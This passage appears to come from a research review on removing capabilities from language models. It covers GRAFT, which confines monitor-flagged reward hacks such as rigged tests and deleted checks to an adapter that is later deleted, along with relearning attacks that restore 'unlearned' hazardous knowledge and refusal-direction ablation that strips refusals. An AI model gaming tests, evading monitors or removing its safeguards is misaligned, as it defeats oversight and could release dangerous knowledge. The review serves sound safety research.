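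2. If the monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, with its gradient doubled.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, both adapters learn from it.
4. Alongside this, the model practises separate anchor tasks with the forget adapter off, and only the retain adapter learns from them.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged answers only about half as strongly as unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

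GRAFT also changes how training judges an answer. The usual algorithm compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest answers score +0.25 and −0.75, and the retain adapter, which learns only from those two, would mostly receive discouragement. GRAFT averages only the unflagged answers. That average is 0.5, and the honest answers score +0.5 and −0.5. (The algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't affect the point.)

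The main experiment used Countdown-Code, a task in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 44 + 19 + 35 = 98. The model returns both its solution and the program that tests it, and gets full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the check that each number was used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these.

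| Qwen3-8B model | Answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | About 26%, by removing the check |
| Both adapters trained on everything, then one deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, by making the test accept anything |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor tasks, after deletion | 0.4% |

This directly compares substitution with deletion. The penalty eliminated the hack that the monitor could detect, but unflagged hacks still earned full reward, and training moved the model towards one of them. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the penalised model never hacked. With GRAFT, avoiding the monitor earned the model no extra reward. The model learned the detectable hack in the forget adapter and lost it when Ward and colleagues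 deleted that adapter.

Two of the controls support this reading. Deleting an adapter without routing left a lot of hacking, so the benefit came from the routing. Leaving out the anchor tasks made no significant difference, so training on them can't explain the low hack rate in this experiment. With no opportunity to hack, GRAFT's final model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model, about as many as the best alternatives.

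The deletion removed a learned tendency to hack but left the ability, because the frozen model already hacked in 4.7% of its answers and all its weights remain.

In a simpler experiment, a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for the right answer. A flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of several needless words, including "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". Without a penalty, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. With the penalty of 10 that Ward and colleagues used here, "actually yellow" earns −8.9, "yellow" earns 1 and "indeed yellow" still earns 1.1, so training favours the hack that the monitor misses. GRAFT leaves both hacks at 1.1, so switching from "actually" to "indeed" doesn't increase the reward.

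Ward and colleagues tested a 135-million-parameter model in six small environments of this kind. Penalties and filtering left high rates of undetected hacking. GRAFT had the lowest hack rate of the methods tested, and its final model was better at the intended tasks than the original.

### Why the unflagged hacks went too

Unflagged hacks earn full reward under GRAFT and update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter might be expected to leave them behind. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could prevent this:

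- **Preempted exploration:** a model that already earns full reward from a flagged hack has little to gain from finding another.
- **Inoculation:** the forget adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, so they produce smaller updates.
- **Absorption:** the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update.

Preempted exploration is consistent with the Countdown-Code result, because the other hacks never took hold there during GRAFT training. The low hack rate in that environment is therefore not evidence that deleting one learned hack removes others. In some of the small environments, though, the model produced unflagged hacks throughout training that disappeared when the forget adapter was removed, so those results need another explanation.

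Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory runs, gradient sizes did not separate the two adapters as clearly as they had separated the parameters in SGTM. A supervised coding experiment offers some indirect support. GRAFT did better there than a forget adapter trained beforehand and then frozen, so inoculation by a fixed adapter can't be the whole explanation.

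Ward and colleagues also tested the Countdown-Code model on two other coding tasks. On one, it hacked in 39.6% of its answers before the deletion, compared with 11.5% for the original model. Its most common hack was writing the expected test answers into its solution. That wasn't possible in Countdown-Code, so the forget adapter had learned something more general than one trick. Deleting the adapter lowered the hack rate to 9.9%. But with four of five prompt formats that differed more from the training format, the adapter hardly affected the hack rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

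GRAFT fails when what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't generalize to unflagged ones. In an environment based on addition, the monitor detected "indeed" and missed three other needless words. When Ward and colleagues changed the monitor to detect those three words and miss "indeed", the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

Confinement can also fail when the reward favours hacking too strongly. In one version of a sorting task, the prompts that rewarded a hack were hard to distinguish from the others, so the model used the hack on all of them and produced no honest answers for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better on this version because it gave the model an incentive to sort honestly.

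Some alternatives also do nearly as well as GRAFT in easier conditions. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. It left more hacking than GRAFT in the main Countdown-Code test, but performed equally well when only half the prompts allowed hacking. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

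### The ablated model is partly trained

These methods don't simply delete a part and accept whatever behaviour remains. Each of them can train the network to work without that part, either during the main training or afterwards:

| Method | Training without the removable part |
|---|---|
| ERA | Brief fine-tuning on ordinary text after the deletion |
| SGTM | Labelled retain data, throughout training |
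| GRAM | General text on which no module runs |
| GRAFT | Anchor tasks, throughout training |

In GRAM, when a random module ran on every batch of general text (p_cr = 1), the core never trained alone, and its score with all modules deleted fell to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at moderate settings. GRAFT worked without anchor tasks in Countdown-Code, but in the small environments, leaving them out reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two cases and below the original model's level in a third.

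SGTM and GRAM train the reduced network on general text, which qualifies the claim that nobody trained in a replacement. They give it no target output, such as a refusal or gibberish, for biology or virology questions, so it answers them by applying what it learned elsewhere. But the training does teach the reduced network to produce fluent text, so fluency after the deletion is not evidence that the removed part was unimportant.

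GRAFT comes closer to substitution in the six small environments, because Ward and colleagues took the anchor tasks from the same environment as the main training and penalised flagged hacks in them. The deployed model therefore received some direct training against hacking, though on far fewer examples than a model trained with penalties throughout. When Ward and colleagues used only prompts that didn't reward hacking as anchor tasks, the final models still didn't hack, but much of their improvement on the intended tasks could have come from the anchor tasks.

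### What routing requires

SGTM and GRAM must be used from the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. GRAFT can start from a finished model, but only before the unwanted behaviour develops. None of them can help someone who downloads a model and then wants to remove a subject from it. The developer also has to choose the domains, the size of the reserved parts and the strength of the masking in advance. Cloud and colleagues found that results were sensitive to choices like these.

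Some knowledge can't be separated cleanly from the rest. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a model that lacks it will also be worse at ordinary biology. SGTM's 38% penalty in medicine, chemistry and the environment is an example. Routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering, but it can't remove a shared skill from one use and keep it for another. Somebody could also supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

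The evidence on knowledge removal also comes mostly from measuring how well models predict text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities such as WMDP. A model with a higher loss on biology text may still be able to give useful answers about biology.

Roland and colleagues also don't know whether instruction tuning, which would turn one of these models into a chat assistant, would strengthen the separation between modules or weaken it. If the virology module is on during tuning, for example, training on answers to virology questions could teach the core some of what the module was meant to contain.

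## How quickly removed material returns under further training

A relearning test fine-tunes an edited model on forget data and measures how fast the removed ability returns. A fast return suggests that the edit left the knowledge in the weights. But any capable model will eventually learn the material from the forget data, even if it never saw it before. As Deeb and Roger point out, the number of training steps alone can't show whether the edit hid the information or removed it.

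For comparison, the tester needs to give the same fine-tuning to a data-filtered model, which was trained without the removed material. If an edited model regains an ability in 50 steps and the data-filtered model needs 350, the edited model had a large head start, but if both need 50, the test gives no evidence that anything survived. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the same standard to fine-tuning on harmless text. Such fine-tuning should not bring back forgotten content in a model retrained without that content, but it often does in an unlearned model.

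Slow relearning can also mislead, because a badly damaged model learns everything slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes attacks on 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Other methods, such as RepNoise, aim to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise, using a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

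### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's own test retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts (T) and tests it on unrelated ones (V), so it doesn't need a data-filtered model. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four datasets: dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed, and birth years of invented people. Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning used plain text and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass just by suppressing one format. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retain data. The main results cover only settings that reduced accuracy on retain data by at most 5%.

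The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for every method on the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining. Correct guesses inflate this figure slightly. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the attacked model scored 52.8%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 79% if both scores were measured above the 25% expected from guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that retain accuracy fell to 25%, the attack restored high accuracy on the dates.

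For the invented birthdays, recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a never-taught model would achieve. However, the original model learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is shallow and easier to reverse. They recommend testing on facts from pretraining.

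Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack recovers knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the information stored in the first half stayed intact. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after the attack. They expect the attack to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. The attack also can't test whether a skill such as coding has been removed, because a skill doesn't divide into unrelated facts.

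### Unlearning along smaller directions

By 2026, some methods had become much more resistant to this attack. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at which directions in activation space each step changed. They ordered the directions by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the largest variance, and the attack reversed those changes first. In their approximate theory, the share of a change that the attack reverses after t steps is

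1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time the attack has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) projects the largest directions out of the activations before computing the unlearning loss. It works best with an earlier technique that projects such directions out of the gradients. The strongest combination used both projections and a loss that trains feed-forward layers to produce outputs perpendicular to their original ones.

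| Questions | Original model | RMU, before and after attack | Strongest combination, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, 54.6% | 25.9%, 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, 49.8% | 22.8%, 26.4% |
| Dates | 68.4% | 33.0%, 64.3% | 25.9%, 30.9% |

General damage can't easily explain the resistance, since the combination scored 64.7% on MMLU in the cybersecurity test, compared with 65.1% for the original model. But the theory predicts slow recovery along small directions, and well-hidden knowledge would also recover slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training would not reliably rebuild those directions, but their experiments cover only limited attacks. Their method is also a form of substitution, because the training pushes the model away from its original outputs while the projections control how that training changes the weights.

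### Pruned concepts

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons from DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 models fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then retrained the models. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

The performance measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged names that are correct with the share of real names found. In DistilBERT, pruning cut the score from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928.

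The pruned model's recovery after two passes of retraining shows that pruning doesn't prevent relearning, but not that the model still held the concept. The retraining data contained labelled place names, and the original models had needed only three passes to learn the task, so two may have been enough for the surviving neurons to learn it afresh. The experiment has no reference model trained on filtered data for comparison.

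In DistilGPT2, pruning the top-ranked half of neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The randomly pruned model also recovered more slowly, reaching 0.330 after two passes and exceeding its original score only after eight. Lo and colleagues say they expected this, but it also suggests that the ranking missed many of the neurons the model relied on.

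When the concept returned, its distribution across the layers had changed. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, up from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers. The DistilGPT2 evidence is less clear, because two tables in the paper give different locations for the concept before pruning.

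Neurons that took up the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight passes they included "Bronze" again. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a pruned model needs to monitor more than the neurons that originally represented the concept.

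### Models with removable parts

Gradient routing should do better if it keeps the knowledge out of the parameters that remain. Shilov and colleagues tested this on their Wikipedia models after deleting the part reserved for biology. They fine-tuned every remaining parameter on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on everything.

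| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (removes biology) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (removes related subjects too) | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount, and the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

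SGTM also makes a model slightly worse at general knowledge, which might slow its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took filtered models from earlier in training (step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one), when their general performance was about as poor as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn the removed material as the weakly filtered model, and was ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. The loss of general knowledge therefore doesn't explain SGTM's large advantage over RMU, though it might explain its small advantage over the weak filter.

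In the same check, the SGTM model's loss on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially. This also fits the main result, because the SGTM model started out worse at biology than either filtered model but caught up in about the same time, though the final step count doesn't show the fast early recovery.

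Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of fine-tuning instead of the target. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give all possible next tokens equal probability on forget data. In the experiment with children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each forgotten topic. A forget score of 1 means that the model matches an ordinary one.

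| Method | Forget score before fine-tuning | Forget score after |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 |

With fine-tuning, the scores for GRAM and filtering rose by almost the same amount, while MaxEnt lost nearly all its effect. GRAM's result depends on p_as, the probability that forget data also updates the core. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased its score after fine-tuning from 0.78 to 0.97, so deletion gave almost no lasting protection at p_as = 1.

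For virology and the other technical domains, the attack used 512 passages from each forgotten domain, about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over this text and kept the best result. In the 800-million-parameter models, fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and fine-tuning restored less of the forgotten ability in the larger ones.

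Part of that trend comes from the design of the test, because the attack stayed the same size while the training sets grew. The attack's half a million tokens equalled about a fifth of the original text in each domain for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues warn that a much larger attack would partly restore the ability even in filtered models. The trend is therefore stronger evidence that GRAM resembles filtering at each size than that larger models are safer against a determined attacker.

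### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested under ideal conditions whether a developer could get the same protection by training a finished model to behave exactly like a filtered one. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Both the bilingual model and a new, randomly initialised model were trained to give the same output probabilities as the oracle on both languages.

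Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the oracle, while the new student learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened when the models were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A model with two weights shows how networks with the same outputs can relearn at very different speeds. Its output is g·k and the correct answer is 1, where k holds the knowledge and g controls whether it reaches the output. A suppressed model with g = 0 and k = 1 and a new model with g = 0 and k = 0.1 both output 0. One gradient step on the loss ½(1 − gk)², with a learning rate of 0.1, raises g by 0.1·k and leaves k unchanged because g is zero. The suppressed model then outputs 0.1 and the new one 0.001. The suppressed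 model recovers a hundred times more in that step because it still has the knowledge in k and only needs to increase g.

### Damaging the network and rebuilding it

Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers, because developers don't have a perfect oracle to imitate. They applied gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to a model and then distilled the result into a new network. The students relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The students start without their teachers' weights, so they can learn only what the teachers' outputs reveal.

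A student model inherits the faults of a poor teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% of those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student was also less robust than the MaxEnt student, though still more robust than a model treated with RMU alone.

Training a new network is expensive. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) reduces the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

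θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. Lee and colleagues then distilled the unlearned model into the copy until it reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retained skills or had trained once on the whole pretraining set.

More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. The noise mattered less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

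UNDO's results were weaker on a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B and attacked the model in seven ways on the WMDP questions. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to insufficient repair, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

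UNDO appears to remove more information than several methods that only delete, even though it includes a lot of replacement training. MaxEnt trains the teacher towards equal probabilities, and the student learns to copy them. Shrinking or randomising every weight also damages copies of the knowledge that nobody has located, and training the student to match the teacher doesn't push it to rebuild knowledge missing from the teacher's outputs.

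### The missing test for projections

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a relearning test on a language model edited with LEACE or directional ablation. The closest result for LEACE is that the profession classifier regained much of its gender bias when refitted, but only one layer was retrained.

PISCES, another method that edits weights directly, uses a sparse autoencoder to find a concept's features and edits them out of the parameters (*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, 2025). After fine-tuning on related text that left out the test answers, accuracy on the erased concepts returned to 51.5% in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama. With the next most effective method in Gemma, it returned to 85.4%. Without a comparison model trained on filtered data, nobody can tell how much of PISCES's recovery was new learning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026)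 describes PISCES as designed to suppress the generation of a concept, a more modest aim than removal.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined recovery in networks trained on logical rules. After the researchers erased one rule from a network, fine-tuning on unrelated rules could restore it. Nearly all of the change in the relevant weights during fine-tuning was back towards their values before the erasure, so the fine-tuning mostly reversed the edit.

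Directional ablation looks vulnerable to the same kind of reversal because it leaves intact the weights that read from the ablated direction, much like setting g to zero and keeping k. Fine-tuning would probably restore the ablated behaviour quickly, but confirming this would require an experiment with a suitable reference model.

The tests so far use different models, data and measures, so each relearning cost is informative only next to its reference:

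| Method | What was deleted | When | Relearning cost | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Nothing | After training | 50 steps, 13 million tokens | Filtered: 325 to 350 steps |
| MaxEnt | Nothing | After training | Score rises from 0.84 to 0.98 | Filtered: 0.78 to 0.87 |
| Neuron pruning (DistilBERT) | Half the neurons | After fine-tuning | Two passes restore most of the F1 score | None |
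| PISCES | Concept features in the weights | After training | Accuracy returns to 51.5% or 65.4% | Other unlearning methods only |
| LEACE, directional ablation | One or more directions | After training | No published test found | – |
| SGTM | One attention head and 64 neurons per layer | After routing throughout training | 350 steps, 92 million tokens | Filtered: 325 to 350 steps |
| GRAM | One module per domain in each layer | After routing throughout training | Score rises from 0.77 to 0.86 | Filtered: 0.78 to 0.87 |
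| UNDO | Part of every weight's value | After unlearning, before distillation | Similar to filtering at the strongest setting | Filtered |

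## What the model does in place of what was removed

A language model with a part deleted still assigns every token a probability, so it still produces an answer. Unless the model was trained to give that answer, the answer comes from the remaining parts, which compute with whatever value replaces the deleted part's output. That value can harm the model's performance more than the loss of information does, so an edited model's errors are a poor measure of how much information the deletion removed.

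### The value that fills the gap

A transformer component has no blank output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to write something in its place. Researchers mostly choose between three values:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, picked at random.

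Suppose a component outputs 4 when an organisation's founding year is 1948 and 6 when it is 1949. Later layers turn this output a into a probability:

P(1949) = σ(2(a − 5))

where σ is the logistic function. If the two years are equally common, the ablations compare as follows:

| Value written in | Probability given to 1949 | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 12% or 88%, correctly | 100% | 0.13 |
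| Mean (5) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Resample (4 or 6) | 12% or 88%, at random | 50% | 1.13 |
| Zero | 0.005% | 50% | 5.00 |

Every ablation removes the same information and reduces accuracy to chance, but the losses differ sevenfold. Setting the component to zero puts it far below its normal range, so it affects later layers as overwhelming evidence for 1948 would.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the arrival of false information "spoofing". A spoofed value can make the model process one text as if it were another. It can also clash with the signals from other components and produce a combination that no training text ever produced. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does least harm:

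a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the original model's output on a text X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss. No value chosen without looking at the text can give a lower average loss than a*. This includes a value drawn at random, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In the example above, a* is 5.

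In a test on GPT-2 Small, the task was to work out which of two names comes next. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. At least two thirds of the damage from each standard method therefore came from the inserted value rather than from the missing information.

Replacing activations with their mean doesn't always do less damage than setting them to zero. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging. Sometimes the choice hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap well within the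 variation between runs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) edited weights instead of activations and found that replacing them with the average weight had almost the same effect as zeroing them, because that average is already close to zero.

Zeroing a large part of a network can help preserve its answer. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that a prediction depended on and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Most of what a model writes at a given position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing removes that effect, much as deleting a component can switch off others that counteract it.

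The choice of replacement value also affects how much information is removed. A component's output on a text x is an average μ over a chosen set of texts plus a variation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, but mean ablation removes only δ(x), so information that is the same across all the chosen texts stays in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage for studying narrow tasks, but it is a drawback for deletion. If a developer replaced a virology module's output with its average over virology papers, the edited model would contain a value computed from the forget data, which zero ablation would avoid.

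Training can make zero a normal activation value. McGrath and colleagues note that zero ablation usually produces abnormal activations unless the network was trained with some form of layer dropout, which switches off whole layers at random. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) has a similar effect, because it trains on labelled retain data with the reserved part of the network set to zero. But the network never processes labelled forget data without the reserved part until the developer deletes that part.

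### Correcting the probabilities

Shilov and colleagues found that a model can give the relevant words extremely low probabilities after the deletion, possibly lower than random guessing would. A likely reason in their bilingual experiment is that the reduced network was trained only on English, where Spanish words should get almost zero probability. The loss on Spanish then becomes very high even if the model retains much of its ability in Spanish.

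An invented vocabulary of three words shows the problem. A Spanish sentence calls for "perro", and two ablated models give these scores:

| | perro | gato | dog | Loss | Loss after adding 12 to both Spanish words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with some Spanish left | 2 | 0 | 12 | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| Model with none left | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12.0 | 1.10 |

Guessing evenly among the three words would give a loss of 1.10. Before the correction, both models appear to do far worse than that. After it, the first model is clearly better than guessing at predicting which Spanish word fits, while the second does exactly as well as guessing.

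The real correction adds one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens. Shilov and colleagues choose these numbers after training to minimise

L = L_forget + 100·L_retain

Because of the factor of 100, the correction can improve predictions on the forget data only where this barely worsens predictions on ordinary text. A token's number is the same in every sentence, so it can make "perro" more likely in general but not specifically where the word belongs.

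The correction works like a very weak recovery attack. It has full access to the forget data and could teach a model how common each Spanish word is, making the model look slightly more knowledgeable than it was. Shilov and colleagues therefore apply it to the filtered models too. The correction also can't undo suppression that depends on context, so a high corrected loss doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

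The SGTM model's high loss on biology came from doing worse on biology text generally, not from a few words with extreme losses. After the correction, many biology tokens had moderately higher losses than in the filtered models, with no cluster of extreme ones.

### When a model can no longer refuse

When ablating a refusal direction stops a model from refusing, the model doesn't always comply instead. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated one component of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Before the ablation, the model refused every harmful prompt in the test. Afterwards it refused 75%, deflected 15% and did neither on 10%. A typical deflection described the request as dangerous or discussed the law, but left out the harmful content.

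*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied models' replies to people who express suicidal thoughts. Ablating the refusal direction cut Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 12%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 87% to 2%. Ablating a random direction made almost no difference. In all six comparisons on messages about suicide, models with the refusal direction ablated less often acknowledged the person's suicidal thoughts, which is part of an appropriate response. In five of the six, the RubRIX assessment flagged more of their replies.

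General ability can suffer too. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used Heretic, a tool that searches for a good ablation strength at each layer, to edit a 20-billion-parameter model derived from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at many strengths. The table shows relative changes in score on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) and IFEval (following simple instructions), and the average over seven tests. The shift is the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on calibration prompts.

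| Model | Refusals left | Shift | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B model | 87% | 0.21 | −6.9% | +1.1% | −3.0% | +4.2% | −0.8% |
| 20B model | 57% | 0.43 | −13.0% | +0.3% | −2.2% | +4.4% | −2.3% |
| 20B model | 10% | 1.22 | −17.3% | +0.8% | −7.8% | +5.8% | −5.6% |
| 20B model | 4% | 2.62 | −21.8% | −1.7% | −10.4% | +6.8% | −10.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 0.10 | −17.1% | −18.2% | −17.7% | −8.0% | −12.3% |

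The 20B model's maths score held at every edit strength, while Gemma's fell by almost a fifth. Gemma also had the smallest shift in the table and the largest average loss, so a small shift on calibration prompts doesn't guarantee that an edit has preserved the model's abilities. FitzGerald and colleagues read some of the heavily edited 20B model's new mistakes and found no obvious pattern. The model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

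The tool matters as well as the model. Young compared three of them on GSM8K:

| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |

Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed by at most 1.6 points. Yi's large loss in maths occurred with only one tool, which suggests that a model can stop refusing without getting worse at maths. But Young reports the remaining refusals only for Heretic, so the other tools may have done less harm because they removed fewer refusals.

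### Changes in judgement and tone

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether building refusal ablation into a model's weights (popularly called "abliteration") changes the model's attitudes. Two models and their publicly available ablated versions predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each version made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Whether a share rises or falls in a given week is close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model reflects their inclinations more than their skill.

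| | Gemma 4 26B, before and after | Qwen3 30B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | 12.2 points more often | 7.4 points more often |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68, 2.73 | 3.46, 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79, 2.18 | 1.29, 2.28 |

The rise in optimism appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. The ablated Gemma gave slightly lower confidence numbers but used fewer words of doubt. Its predictions were as consistent across repeated attempts as before the ablation.

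The original models never refused this task, so the edit can't have released opinions that refusals had been blocking. Fafuła registered three predictions in advance, and only the rise in optimism was confirmed. The predicted fall in very low confidence ratings was not. The third prediction, fewer words of doubt, counts as exploratory because Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run. The results on average confidence and concessions are also exploratory. Both ablated models came from one publisher whose procedure isn't fully public, and the study used one task in Polish. It also had no control with a random direction ablated, so the changes may come from editing the weights in general rather than from removing the refusal direction.

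*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) included a random-direction control in a test of moral judgement. Ablating the refusal direction lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, while random directions of the same size left it at about 74.7%. Ablation at half strength lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, although the model still refused 90% of the time. The test had only 48 questions, so these drops represent seven and four answers, respectively. In OLMo and Qwen models, the changes were no larger than those from random directions.

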